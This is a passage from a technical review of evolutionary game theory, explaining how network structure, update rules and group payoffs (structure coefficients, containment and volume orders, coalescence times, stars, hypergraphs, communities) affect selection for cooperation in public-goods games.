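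Some rankings of population structures still hold across a very broad class of games. In every game of this class, cooperation under death-birth updating is at least as easy on a large network with four neighbours per player and no triangles as it is with random mixing. This is not guaranteed if players update by pairwise comparison.

These results assume weak selection. Unless stated otherwise, "selection favours cooperation" means that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a lone defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

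### One number for two players

Suppose two cooperators earn R each and two defectors earn P each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns S and the defector earns T. Tarnita, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009), in *Strategy selection in structured populations*, showed that selection favours cooperation if

σR + S > T + σP

The structure coefficient, σ, can depend on the network, the update rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. Nowak and colleagues explain that σ is 1 in a large well-mixed population, and that a value above 1 gives more weight to meetings between players of the same type.

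On a large regular network without triangles, we can find σ by counting neighbours. For two-player games, we only need to consider a population in which half the players cooperate. If each player in this population has four neighbours, two-thirds of a cooperator's neighbours also cooperate on average.

Suppose each player has four neighbours. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator and a defector compete for the site of a dead player, Z. The cooperator's other three neighbours include two cooperators and one defector on average, and Z is equally likely to have been a cooperator or a defector. The cooperator therefore has an average of 2.5 cooperators and 1.5 defectors as neighbours, so σ = 2.5/1.5 = 5/3. Under pairwise comparison, the competing defector is itself one of the cooperator's neighbours, so the cooperator has two neighbours of each type on average and σ = 1, as in a well-mixed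 population. With k neighbours, σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1) under death-birth updating and 1 under pairwise comparison.

Population structure can change which strategy selection favours in a coordination game. In one such game, two cooperators earn 5 each, a cooperator who meets a defector earns nothing, and a defector always earns 3. In a well-mixed population, selection favours defection because 5 + 0 is less than 3 + 3. In a structured population with σ = 5/3, it favours cooperation because (5/3 × 5) + 0, or about 8.3, is more than 3 + (5/3 × 3), or 8.

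If mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection, a higher σ always makes the condition easier to meet. Comparing σ is therefore enough to rank any two structures, whatever the other payoffs are.

### Why larger groups need several numbers

In a group of five, a player can have anywhere from zero to four co-players of its own type. Let a_j be a cooperator's payoff when j of its co-players cooperate, and b_j a defector's. Peña, Wu and Traulsen (2016), in *Ordering structured populations in multiplayer cooperation games*, start from the condition

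Σ σ_j(a_j − b_{G−1−j}) > 0, summed from j = 0 to j = G − 1

Each term compares a cooperator who has j cooperating co-players with a defector who has j defecting co-players. In all the structures below, the coefficients are never negative, so we can scale them to sum to 1. Then σ_j acts as the effective probability that a player has j co-players of its own type. σ_j differs from the actual frequency of such groups because it also reflects who competes with whom.

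Scaling removes one degree of freedom, leaving one independent number for pairs and four for groups of five. In the linear game, only the average number of own-type co-players matters, but in other games the spread matters too. For example, in groups of three, one structure might always give players exactly one co-player of their own type, while another gives them none or two with equal probability. The average is one in both structures. If a good requires all three players to contribute, selection can never favour cooperation in the first structure, but it favours cooperation in the second when the benefit to each player is more than twice the cost.

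In a large well-mixed population, every σ_j equals 1/G. For groups of five consecutive players on a large cycle with death-birth updating, the effective probabilities that a player has 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 co-players of its own type are 10%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 30%, compared with 20% each under random mixing. A player on the cycle is therefore less likely to have no co-players of its own type and more likely to share its type with all four.

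### The containment order

Peña and colleagues call a game a cooperation game if nobody's payoff falls when one more co-player cooperates, and everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect. This definition covers linear public-goods games and those with synergy, discounting or thresholds, provided that full cooperation is worth its cost.

One structure ranks above another in the containment order if it favours cooperation in every cooperation game where the other does. The games in which the lower-ranked structure favours cooperation are then a subset of those in which the higher-ranked structure does.

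Suppose only contributors can use a good, and each receives b if the group has enough contributors and nothing otherwise. Contributing costs c, and defectors always earn zero. Selection favours cooperation if c/b is below the effective probability that a cooperator has enough cooperating co-players.

The table gives this limit for groups of five in populations of 60, using the coefficients that Peña and colleagues list. The last two rows describe populations made up of separate groups that sometimes split in two when they reach their maximum size. All four rows assume death-birth updating.

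| Structure | 2 contributors needed | 3 needed | 4 needed | 5 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 80% | 59% | 39% | 19% |
| Cycle | 90% | 69% | 49% | 28% |
| Six groups of up to ten | 86% | 71% | 57% | 43% |
| Ten groups of up to six | 91% | 83% | 74% | 66% |

In every column, the cycle has a higher limit than random mixing, and ten groups of six have a higher limit than the cycle. But the cycle and the six groups of ten can't be ranked this way, because the cycle has the higher limit when two contributors are enough and the six groups have the higher limit when the good requires more.

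These four columns are enough to compare structures for every five-player cooperation game. In any such game, the difference a_j − b_{G−1−j} never falls as j rises, so it is the sum of a constant and a series of upward steps. Each column compares the structures for one of these steps. A structure that is at least as good as another in every column is therefore at least as good in every such game.

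Peña and colleagues also give a shortcut that requires only the coefficients. One structure ranks above another if its coefficients start below the other's and cross them exactly once as j increases. If the coefficients cross twice, neither structure ranks above the other.

Under these tests, the cycle provably ranks above a well-mixed population of the same size, for any population and group size. Larger well-mixed populations also rank above smaller ones. If there are many more groups than members per group, the group-splitting population ranks above every other structure. Players then effectively meet only their own type, so selection favours cooperation whenever everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

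The containment order doesn't show how large an advantage is. It also compares only fixation probabilities, so the higher-ranked structure could still have a worse tipping point or take longer to reach full cooperation.

### The volume order

When neither structure contains the other, Peña and colleagues use the volume order, which ranks a structure higher if selection favours cooperation in a larger share of games. To define this share, suppose we draw every payoff at random between 0 and 1 and keep only the draws that produce a cooperation game. In a large well-mixed population, selection favours cooperation in 60% of two-player games, 53% of three-player games and close to half of games with many players.

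If one structure ranks above another in the containment order, it ranks at least as high in the volume order, but the reverse isn't true. Peña and colleagues compare a cycle of 1,000 players with ten groups of up to 100. The cycle ranks higher in the containment order for games of up to seven players. With eight or more, each structure is better for cooperation in some games. The cycle still favours cooperation in more games up to 12 players, and the separate groups do so from 13 onwards.

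The volume order is a poor guide to any particular public-goods game. A five-player game has ten payoffs, while a linear game depends on only a few numbers, so random draws almost never produce a linear game. A structure could be better for most randomly drawn games but worse for every public-goods game that biologists study. The draws also include many games in which cooperating doesn't lower the cooperator's own payoff, and Peña and colleagues suggest that future work exclude them.

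The update rule can affect both orders even without a network. Under aspiration dynamics, players tend to change strategy when their payoff falls short of a target, without comparing themselves with anyone else. For groups of five in a well-mixed population, this gives effective probabilities of about 6%, 25%, 38%, 25% and 6%. Aspiration dynamics makes cooperation easier than death-birth updating does if a contributors-only good needs two contributors, but much harder if it needs all five. It also ranks higher in the volume order, although in large populations neither rule contains the other for groups of three or more.

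### Cycles, other regular networks and lattices

In *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, Peña and colleagues calculate coefficients for regular networks under death-birth updating. As in their results described earlier, each player plays a single game with its neighbours.

On a cycle of N players, the exact coefficients are 1/[2(N − 2)], 1/2 and (N − 3)/[2(N − 2)]. For a large cycle, they become 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and the condition is

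a_1 + a_2 > b_0 + b_1

This compares players at the boundary between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors. When a player at the boundary dies, a cooperator and a defector compete for its site, and each has another player of its own type on its far side. The dead player could have been of either type, so the cooperator earned a_1 or a_2 and the defector earned b_0 or b_1.

Selection can therefore favour cooperation even if a player would always earn more by defecting, which is impossible in a well-mixed population. In the linear game with groups of three, the threshold for r is 1.5 on the single-game cycle, 1.8 on the cycle with overlapping groups, and 3 under random mixing. Peña and colleagues show that the single-game cycle ranks above the overlapping one in the containment order for any population of more than four. Overlapping groups are worse for cooperation because they pass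 some of a cooperator's benefits to players two steps away, who compete with it under death-birth updating.

For networks with more neighbours, Peña and colleagues use pair approximation. With three neighbours, the effective probabilities are 5%, 22%, 42% and 31%, compared with 25% each under random mixing. The two lists cross once, so the network ranks higher. They used this test to show that networks help in every cooperation game for all k from 3 to 100.

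In the volunteer's dilemma, selection favours volunteering if b/c exceeds 1/σ_{G−1}, where σ_{G−1} is the effective probability that all of a player's co-players are of its own type. With three neighbours, pair approximation predicts that the required b/c falls from 4 under random mixing to 3.2. As described earlier, simulated rings and lattices with six or more neighbours did worse than random mixing in this game.

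Peña and colleagues note that death-birth updating on these networks helps cooperation in any linear cooperation game. Lattices with many loops are therefore better than random mixing for some games and worse for others, and no calculation based on loop-free networks can show this. The reversal also depends on how the cost is divided, since they report it only when every volunteer pays the full cost, not when volunteers share it.

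### Who can use the good, and how returns change

The models so far compare players who always contribute with players who never do. If instead everyone contributes with probability z, except a mutant who contributes slightly more often, this small difference changes payoffs almost linearly. A single number is therefore enough again to compare population structures, whatever the group size and however nonlinear the benefits.

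Peña and colleagues express this number as the scaled relatedness coefficient, κ = (σ − 1)/(σ + 1), and apply earlier results by Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2015). The coefficient plays the part of genetic relatedness in Hamilton's rule, the classic condition for altruism to evolve. Contributing more often spreads if

(change in own payoff) + κ × (total change in co-players' payoffs) > 0

For overlapping groups of five on a large four-neighbour network without triangles, the linear thresholds imply κ = 0.1 under death-birth updating and κ = 0 under pairwise comparison. The effect of a positive κ depends on who can use the good. The next table assumes groups of five in which each contribution is worth the same fixed amount to every user.

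| Who can use the good | Value of a contribution to each user | κ = 0 | κ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.8 times the cost | nobody contributes | everyone contributes |
| Contributors only | one-third of the cost | everyone contributes if z starts above 50% | everyone contributes if z starts above 45% |
| Non-contributors only | 10 times the cost | nobody contributes | players contribute 7% of the time |

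If only contributors can use the good, a rare contributor's co-players can seldom benefit from it, so relatedness does little to get cooperation started. If only non-contributors can use it, relatedness matters most when contributing is rare. But contributors then give up the use of the good, and this loss grows as others contribute more.

If everyone can use the good, a contribution is worth as much on average to each co-player as to the contributor. Relatedness then has the same effect as multiplying r by 1 + κ(G − 1), which is 1.4 here, whether each contribution adds more or less than the last. If each adds 80% as much as the last and r = 7, relatedness raises the stable contribution rate from 40% to 77%. If each adds 20% more than the last and r = 3, it lowers the tipping point from 68% to 22%.

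Under death-birth updating, this approach predicts that cooperation is easier on a regular network than in a well-mixed population of the same size, unless all players are neighbours of one another. Peña and colleagues point out that this doesn't match their lattice simulations of the volunteer's dilemma, in which players either always or never volunteered, so the strategies were as different as possible.

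The same limitation applies to Zhu and colleagues' model of synergistic and discounting groups. With κ = 0, a network using pairwise comparison would not change the direction of selection on small differences in behaviour, however many groups were synergistic. The effects the study found require cooperators and defectors to behave very differently.

### A general equation for regular networks

Wang and colleagues' equations, used earlier for synergy and discounting, also cover games with more than two strategies. A researcher specifies the payoff for each way a player's co-players can be divided among the strategies, and the equations give the direction of change. With three strategies in a group of five, the four co-players can be divided in 15 ways. The number of averages to calculate grows with the square of the number of strategies under pairwise comparison and with its cube under death-birth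 updating, so the method remains practical for complicated games.

For two strategies, their equations also yield the coefficients that Peña and colleagues' orders require. With overlapping groups of five and four neighbours per player, averaging over all shares of cooperators gives these effective probabilities:

| Own-type co-players | Well-mixed | Network, pairwise comparison | Network, death-birth |
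|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 19.4% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 20% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 22.4% | 25.2% |
| 4 | 20% | 17.9% | 22.4% |

The death-birth column crosses the well-mixed column once, so the network with death-birth updating ranks above random mixing in the containment order. The pairwise-comparison column crosses the well-mixed column twice, so neither of these two structures ranks above the other. Both average two own-type co-players, so they give the same threshold in the linear game.

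For a public good that everyone can use, these coefficients mean that pairwise comparison on the network gives more weight to the middle contributions in a group and less to the first and last. If the good needs three contributors out of five, selection on the network favours cooperation at a cost of up to 22% of the benefit, compared with 20% under random mixing. If the good needs only one contributor, or all five, the network limit falls to 18%.

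In Zhu and colleagues' game, the first and fifth contributions are worth more on average than the middle three. The network is therefore slightly worse for cooperation when judged by fixation probabilities, whatever the proportion of synergistic groups. With d = 0.6, it raises the required r from 4.24 to 4.32 when 30% of groups are synergistic, and from 2.46 to 2.50 when 60% are. By the tipping points at r = 4, however, the network did better once about a third of groups were synergistic.

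### Why mild and harsh punishment have opposite effects

Wang and colleagues' equations also explain when pairwise comparison on a network changes the outcome of a linear game with two strategies. The difference from random mixing is proportional to

(1 − 2x)[(b_CC − b_CD) − (b_DC − b_DD)]

where x is the share of the first strategy, C, and b_CD is the amount that each D co-player adds to a C player's payoff. The bracket measures how much more a C player than a D player gains when a co-player switches from D to C. In the linear public-goods game, both gain the same amount, so the network has no effect. If the bracket is positive, the network helps whichever strategy is in the minority.

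In peer punishment, for example, punishers contribute to the public good and pay 0.7 to fine each defector in their group. Wang and colleagues set r = 3, with groups of five and a contribution cost of 1. When only punishers and defectors are present, punishers take over if their initial share of the population exceeds the following values.

| Fine | Well-mixed | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 57% | 60% |
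| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 14% | any positive share |

With a mild fine, the tipping point is above one half. Defectors are in the minority at that point, so the network helps them. The network helps the punishers when the fine is harsh, because the tipping point is then below one half. Similarly, in Zhu and colleagues' game, the network raised the tipping point when it was well above one half and lowered it at lower values. The switch wasn't exactly at one half because their game is nonlinear.

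Adding players who contribute but don't punish complicates the result, because they avoid the cost of punishing. Once the fine exceeds about 4.6, defectors still disappear from the network, leaving a mixture of punishers and ordinary contributors. In a well-mixed population, a large enough majority of defectors can survive any fine.

Under pool punishment, punishers pay a fixed fee, and defectors pay a fine if their group contains at least one punisher. With the same costs, the population on the network cycles when the fine is above 2.75. Punishers displace defectors, ordinary contributors displace punishers, and defectors displace the contributors. The network then keeps defectors from taking over permanently, but it doesn't secure lasting cooperation.

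Wang and colleagues found similar outcomes in earlier simulations with stronger selection, but the boundaries between them differed. Their equations rely on weak selection and pair approximation, so they apply only to large regular networks without triangles. Wang and colleagues suggest that triangles have no effect under pairwise comparison, but the exact results they compare with are for two-strategy public-goods games, so this may not hold for nonlinear games.

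Removing the restriction on triangles is harder for nonlinear games than for linear ones. In their review, Wang and colleagues explain that solving the linear game exactly requires only the times at which pairs of players last shared a common source for their strategies. More complex payoffs can require these times for groups of three or more players, because the value of a contribution then depends on what several co-players do together.

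## Exact conditions for irregular networks and overlapping groups

The exact method that traces strategies back to a common source also works when players have different numbers of neighbours. It shows that some irregular networks make cooperation much easier, but that a low threshold for r can also result simply from small groups. The results below again assume weak selection. Unless stated otherwise, selection favours cooperation if a lone cooperator, placed at random, has a fixation probability above 1/N.

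### Tracing strategies backwards

Benjamin Allen and colleagues published the general method in 2017, for two-player games. It starts from a population in which payoffs have no effect. Each player copied its strategy from a neighbour, who had copied it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. A strategy traced backwards in time therefore takes a random walk through the network. The walks that start from two players, i and j, eventually meet (or coalesce). The two players' strategies then come from the same source, so without mutation they must be the same.

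Let τ_ij be the average number of steps before the walks meet, if one of the two walkers, chosen at random, moves at each step. It is zero if i and j are the same player, and otherwise

τ_ij = 1 + ½(average of τ_lj over i's neighbours l) + ½(average of τ_il over j's neighbours l)

There is one such equation for every pair of players, and solving them together gives all the meeting times.

A star is a simple example, with a central player, the hub, connected to all the others, the leaves, which are connected only to the hub. Suppose there are nine leaves. If the walkers are on different leaves, whichever moves must go to the hub, so their meeting time is 1 plus the meeting time from the hub and a leaf. If they are on the hub and a leaf, they meet at the next step if the leaf's walker moves. If the hub's walker moves, it lands on a different leaf eight times out of nine. The meeting time is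 therefore 2.6 steps from the hub and a leaf, and 3.6 from two different leaves.

Meeting times measure assortment. Suppose one of players i and j cooperates and the other defects. A third player l is more likely to cooperate if the cooperator is i than if it is j, and the difference in probability is

(τ_jl − τ_il)/τ_ij

On a very large star, the meeting time is 3 for the hub and a leaf, and 4 for two leaves. If the hub and one leaf have different strategies, the probability that any other leaf cooperates is (4 − 3)/3 = 1/3 higher when the hub is the cooperator than when the leaf is.

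The method is exact, but it needs a lot of memory. A population of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs of players. Wang and colleagues say in their review that populations of about this size already exceed a personal laptop's memory, and that the largest in the literature has about 5,000 players. By contrast, a laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000 players.

### The condition for public-goods games

The meeting times depend only on the network and on how players copy each other, so the same times can be used for different games. Wang and Su combine them with the payoffs of the linear public-goods game with overlapping groups, averaging each player's payoffs over its groups. For each pair of players, they calculate

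Υ_ij = (1/G_i) Σ_g (1/G_g) Σ_l (τ_jl − τ_il)

The first sum covers the G_i groups that i belongs to, and the second covers the members l of each group, including i. This measures how much i benefits from the extra contributions in its groups when i is the cooperator and j the defector. Selection favours cooperation if

r > Σ k_i p_ij τ_ij / Σ k_i p_ij Υ_ij

where both sums cover all pairs, k_i is i's number of neighbours, and p_ij is the probability that a random walk from i ends at j. The walk has one step under pairwise comparison and two under death-birth updating, because those are the distances between competitors. The numerator reflects the cost of contributing and the denominator the benefit.

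The assumption that the first cooperator is placed at random matters on irregular networks. Even without selection, a strategy that starts at the hub of the nine-leaf star takes over with probability 1/2, while one that starts on a leaf does so with probability 1/18. The average over all ten positions is 1/10, as expected for ten individuals.

### Why stars need r above 4

Under death-birth updating, a leaf that dies always receives the hub's strategy, so payoffs matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete for its place. Suppose leaf A cooperates and leaf B defects. Each plays in two groups, the pair it forms with the hub and the large group the hub organises.

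Both leaves receive the same share in the hub's group, and the hub contributes equally to their two pairs. The only difference in benefit is A's own contribution to its pair, of which A gets back half, or rc/2. A pays c in both groups, so it earns more than B if

rc/2 > 2c, or r > 4

This threshold is the same for stars of any size, but under pairwise comparison the threshold is about 4.64 for a star with nine leaves and approaches 4 as the star grows.

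Star networks never favour cooperation in the two-player donation game. Suppose leaf A cooperates and leaf B defects. A loses c to give the hub b, while B loses nothing. Both leaves receive b from the hub if it cooperates and nothing if it defects, so A ends up worse off than B by c, however large b is.

Wang and Su describe stars as particularly good for cooperation and point out that the threshold of 4 is below the 5.79 of a lattice with groups of nine. But this comparison mixes the effect of structure with that of group size. A leaf averages its payoffs over a pair, where it gets back half of what its contribution produces, and a very large group, where it gets back almost nothing. On average it gets back about a quarter, so it receives more than it contributes once r exceeds 4, even if its co-players in groups of these sizes are random.

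The next table makes this comparison for several large networks. The second column gives the value of r at which a typical player (a leaf, if the network has a hub) recovers its own costs.

| Network | Own costs recovered | Pairwise comparison | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 3 | 3 | 1.80 |
| Square lattice, four neighbours | 5 | 5 | 3.57 |
| Star | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Star with leaves linked in pairs | 4.5 | 5.25 | 3.38 |
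| Two stars with linked hubs | 4 | 2.67 | 1.82 |

A single star does no better than this benchmark under either rule. The cycle does better than the star under both rules, although players in both networks have about two neighbours on average. Linking the star's leaves in pairs helps cooperation under death-birth updating but hinders it under pairwise comparison.

Joining two stars matters because a cooperating hub can then compete for the other hub's place with that hub's leaves, which don't share the benefits it receives from its own leaves. If many hubs are all linked to each other and each has many leaves, the thresholds fall to 2 and 1.33. Wang and Su simulated small examples, including a star with nine leaves and three linked hubs with nine leaves each, and the results agreed with the formulas.

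### Random, small-world and scale-free networks

Wang and Su calculated thresholds for 260,000 randomly generated networks of 100 players. The networks differ in their number of links, their clustering and how unequally the links are distributed.

In the first set, every possible link exists with the same probability. Raising that probability gives players more neighbours and makes cooperation harder. It also enlarges the groups, so the higher thresholds don't show that denser networks are worse for cooperation at a given group size.

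The second set consists of small-world networks, which are made by taking a ring in which everyone has four neighbours, two on each side, and redirecting some links at random. Redirecting links breaks up triangles and raises the threshold, but the effect is noticeable only under death-birth updating. The exact formulas for regular networks give an idea of its size. With 100 players and four neighbours each, the death-birth threshold is 3.06 on the original ring and 3.77 on a symmetric network without triangles. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold is 5.21 on both. Average group size stays the same in this second test, so it isolates the effect of how links are arranged better than the first test does.

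In the third set, new players join the network by linking to two existing players, preferring those who already have many links. This produces scale-free networks, in which a few players have far more neighbours than the rest. Strengthening the preference helps cooperation slightly at first but eventually hinders it. Wang and Su caution that a stronger preference also changes other features of the network, such as clustering, so unequal numbers of neighbours may not be the only cause of these effects.

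They also simulated one small-world, one random and one scale-free network. The small-world network was best for cooperation and the scale-free network was worst, even though players in the scale-free network had slightly fewer neighbours on average. Some earlier studies of pairwise games found instead that cooperation benefits when some players have many more neighbours than others. The simulations in the next section show how far this effect depends on selection strength and payoffs.

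### Every small network, and four recorded ones

Wang and Su calculated the threshold for all 12,111 connected networks with three to eight players. They found that a high enough r favours cooperation on all but the six in which every player is linked to every other, so each group is the whole population.

The table compares their results with those for the donation game on the same networks. It gives the percentage of networks on which the threshold for cooperation is at most 30, measured by r in the public-goods game and by the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c in the donation game.

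| Update rule | Public-goods game | Donation game |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 98.6% | 0% |
| Death-birth | 99.1% | 31.7% |

Under death-birth updating, more than half of the networks can't support cooperation in the donation game at any b/c. Wang and Su see this as a fundamental advantage of public-goods games over the donation game. They attribute it to the return that contributors get from their own contributions, which helps contributors only if their competitors are not in all the same groups.

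However, a limit of 30 is high for such small populations. No group has more than eight members, so once r exceeds 8, every player gains by contributing, whatever the others do. Many of the networks counted as supporting cooperation may therefore do so only when there is no dilemma. In the donation game, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff. The survey thus shows that a network can support cooperation in a public-goods game even if it fails to in a donation game, but not that the network supports cooperation better than random mixing does.

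Among eight-player networks, those with few links have the lowest thresholds. The star ranks in the top 1% under pairwise comparison and the top 8% under death-birth updating. The cycle has even lower thresholds, at 4.2 under pairwise comparison and 2.45 under death-birth updating, compared with 4.85 and 4 for the star.

Wang and Su then applied the method to four recorded networks: alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea, the preferred working partners of 29 Australian schoolchildren, feeding links among 69 groups of organisms in Florida's Everglades, and physical contact among 17 barn swallows. In the public-goods game, the threshold for r was between 1.4 and 2.3 times the average number of neighbours, depending on the network, the update rule and whether players averaged their payoffs. In the donation game, cooperation was either impossible or needed a b/c of at least about nine times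 the average number of neighbours.

The alliance network seems to help cooperation only modestly, if at all, compared with random mixing. The tribes have 7.25 allies on average, so r must exceed roughly 13 to 17 for selection to favour cooperation. A well-mixed population of 16 needs r above 15 in groups of eight and above 19 in groups of nine. The network's thresholds are also well above the average group size, so most tribes would probably gain by contributing even at some values of r too low for selection to favour it.

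Wang and Su conclude that networks can't fully explain cooperation in such systems. The Everglades example is also hard to interpret because it is unclear why organisms that eat one another would share a public good or copy each other's strategies.

### Adding up payoffs, and who gains

The results so far assume that players average their payoffs over all their groups. If players add up their payoffs instead, those with many neighbours can gain or lose more. On a large star, adding payoffs lowers the threshold from 4 to 1.5 under pairwise comparison but leaves it at 4 under death-birth updating.

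The meeting times explain the first result. Suppose the hub and one leaf have different strategies and compare payoffs. The probability that any other leaf cooperates is greater by 1/3 if the hub is the cooperator. The hub's pair with that leaf therefore receives 1⅓ more contributions on average when the hub cooperates, one from the hub and 1/3 from the leaf. Each contribution returns rc/2 to the hub, which gives up c to make its own, so the hub earns (2r/3 − 1)c more from the pair by cooperating. This difference is positive if r exceeds 1.5.

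When players add up their payoffs, the hub's many pairs outweigh the leaf's two groups, so the threshold is 1.5. When they average their payoffs, the leaf's payoff counts as much as the hub's. A leaf that cooperates next to a defecting hub earns (1 + r/6)c less than a leaf that defects next to a cooperating hub. The hub's gain exceeds the leaf's loss only if r is above 4.

For two very large stars with linked hubs, adding up payoffs lowers the death-birth threshold from 1.82 to 1, the lowest value at which cooperation benefits the group. Each star usually has a single strategy, and a hub surrounded by cooperators earns (r − 1)c in almost all of its many groups. The threshold is higher for smaller stars, and the exact formula gives 1.50 with ten leaves per hub and 1.07 with 100. On the recorded networks, adding up payoffs usually lowered the threshold only slightly, and it raised the death-birth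 threshold for the schoolchildren and the swallows.

Adding up payoffs also makes earnings under full cooperation less equal. Each player earns (r − 1)c per group, so its total depends on how many groups it belongs to. On the nine-leaf star with r = 3, a cost of 1 and pairwise comparison, selection favours cooperation if players add up their payoffs, but once everyone cooperates, the hub earns 20 and each leaf earns 4. If players average their payoffs, everyone would earn 2 under full cooperation, but selection doesn't favour cooperation.

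Joshua Plotkin and colleagues examine this kind of conflict in a theoretical study in Nature. Plotkin says that "equality and cooperation are often in conflict". According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, they find that cooperation tends to benefit well-connected individuals most. The rule for dividing collective gains affects both how willing people are to cooperate and how unequal the results are, and a rule can encourage cooperation precisely because it concentrates wealth.

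The star shows how such a conflict can arise, but averaging changes which payoffs players compare, not how much the group produces or who receives it, so it is not a policy for sharing wealth. Plotkin's question is more practical because governments and organisations can choose how to divide joint gains. It also shows that a low threshold is not a complete measure of a good outcome, because most members may receive little of what cooperation produces.

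### Choosing a group before choosing whom to copy

In the models above, the links between neighbours determine the groups. A hypergraph instead lists the groups directly, so two players can share a group without either having organised it. Copying can also work differently, with a player comparing whole groups before choosing a member to copy.

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates*, study five such rules in the linear game:

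- pair comparison: choose a random group and a random member, then compare payoffs
- comparison within a group: choose a random group, then favour its successful members
- group death-birth: favour successful groups, then their successful members
- group imitation: do the same, but count the player itself among those it can copy
- comparison between groups: favour successful groups, then copy a random member

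A threshold for each rule can be derived on any hypergraph by combining random walks with the approximation that neighbours' strategies are uncorrelated over time. Simulations closely match the results.

The next table applies their formulas to large populations in which everyone belongs to five groups of five. In the first column, no two groups share more than one player. In the second, groups overlap as they do on a square lattice, where some pairs of groups share two players. The well-mixed threshold is 5.

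| Copying rule | Little overlap | Overlap as on the lattice |
|---|---|---|
| Pair comparison, or comparison within a group | 5 | 5 |
| Group imitation | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Group death-birth | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Comparison between groups | 2.8 | 2.0 |

Cooperators do best when players compare groups but ignore differences within them. Choosing a successful group favours cooperation because such groups tend to have more cooperators, but choosing the group's most successful member then favours defectors. Overlap helps because players who share several groups are more likely to have the same strategy.

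Wang, Yi and colleagues conclude that the first two rules hinder cooperation on every hypergraph, because r must exceed the group size. But if everyone belongs to the same number of equally large groups, their formula gives a threshold of G(N − 1)/(N − G), the same as for a well-mixed population of that size, so the structure neither helps nor hinders cooperation.

They compared group-based copying with pairwise copying on the same hypergraph. One example links 57 members of the US Congress through 108 bills that they sponsored. Choosing a group first lowered the threshold for both death-birth updating and pair comparison. This supports the claim that group-based copying can help, but the best rule has an unusual requirement that players know how well whole groups are doing yet ignore who is doing well within the group they choose.

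Explicit groups don't always help cooperation when copying remains pairwise. In exact calculations for the 93 six-player networks with at least one triangle, a mixture of two-player and three-player games made cooperation easier than two-player games alone on only six networks, with one set of payoffs. However, the three-player games helped consistently when a random link joined two such six-player networks. This suggests that larger groups are most useful when the population contains separate communities, although the comparison is with pairwise interactions, not with a well-mixed population.

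Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues' hyperedge approximation is a less exact alternative for large hypergraphs. It extends pair approximation from linked pairs to whole groups.

### Networks of communities

A clique is a community in which everyone is linked to everyone. In the donation game, a single clique never favours cooperation, however large the benefit. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, show that joining two cliques can make cooperation possible. If the cliques are joined in one way, the required benefit rises so steeply with population size that cooperation may be impractical, but if they are joined in another, it rises much more slowly.

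Pires and Broom (2024), in *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, find that the connections between communities stop mattering if the communities are almost isolated. In their model, each community has Q players, who occasionally visit neighbouring communities. If visits are rare enough, a new strategy either takes over its community or dies out before the next contact between communities.

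Cooperation then spreads one community at a time. A cooperator replaces a defector in a neighbouring community, and cooperation may then take over there. Defectors can spread in the same way. The odds that cooperation gains a community rather than loses one are the same at every link between a cooperating and a defecting community, so the network's shape doesn't affect the fixation probability, though it could affect how long the process takes.

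In the linear game, members of a cooperating community earn (r − 1)c more than members of a defecting one, which makes them more likely to spread their strategy to other communities. But within a mixed community, defectors earn c more than cooperators at each of the Q − 1 stages between one cooperator and all Q members cooperating. With many communities, cooperation wins if r − 1 > Q − 1, or r > Q.

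This result applies to four of the six update rules that Pires and Broom study. Because groups also have Q members, it equals the threshold for a large well-mixed population. The thresholds also match in their other games if we judge the well-mixed population by whether a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector. Under these rules, isolating communities does not by itself make cooperation easier than random mixing does in groups of the same size.

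Under the other two rules, which include death-birth updating, the linear threshold falls to Q/2. An outsider must compete with the rest of a dead player's community for that player's place. Cooperators can enter defecting communities more easily because they earn more and their rivals earn little. The payoff difference between communities therefore counts twice, and death-birth updating also weakens selection within them. Isolated communities reach G/2, the lower limit given earlier for large regular networks with many triangles.

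The next table gives the required ratio of benefit to cost for many communities of five.

| Game | Four rules, or well-mixed | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear public good | 5 | 2.5 |
| Each contribution adds 20% more than the last | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Each adds 20% less than the last | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| One volunteer is enough; each pays the full cost | 5 | 2.5 |
| One volunteer is enough; volunteers share the cost | 2.3 | 1.0 |
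| Contributors get nothing back from their own contribution | never | 4 |

For public goods, smaller communities always lower the requirement, and having more communities also lowers it. In the last game, death-birth updating requires a ratio of 4 with many communities of five, but 16 with only two such communities. Pires and Broom expect the connections between communities to matter again once players visit each other more often, because some groups will then include members of several communities.

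## Computer simulations with strong selection

The theory so far mostly assumes weak selection, under which payoffs barely influence copying, but simulations don't need this assumption. A researcher places players on a network, usually with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors at random positions, and repeatedly applies the copying rule until the share of cooperators settles. Lattices of 400 by 400 players are common and leave room for clusters far larger than the pairs of neighbours that pair approximation tracks.

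With groups of five and pairwise comparison, a large square lattice and a well-mixed population have the same threshold under weak selection, r = 5. Under stronger selection, cooperators survive on the lattice once r exceeds 3.74 but eliminate defectors only above 5.49, according to *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017). Between these values, cooperators and defectors coexist, which can't happen in the linear game under random mixing.

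The lattice therefore makes cooperation easier to sustain but full cooperation harder to reach. In Zhu and colleagues' model with few synergistic groups, the network had the opposite effect on both thresholds. The two results don't contradict each other, because that model used a nonlinear game and weak selection, but neither can be taken as a general rule about structure.

### Space in two-player games

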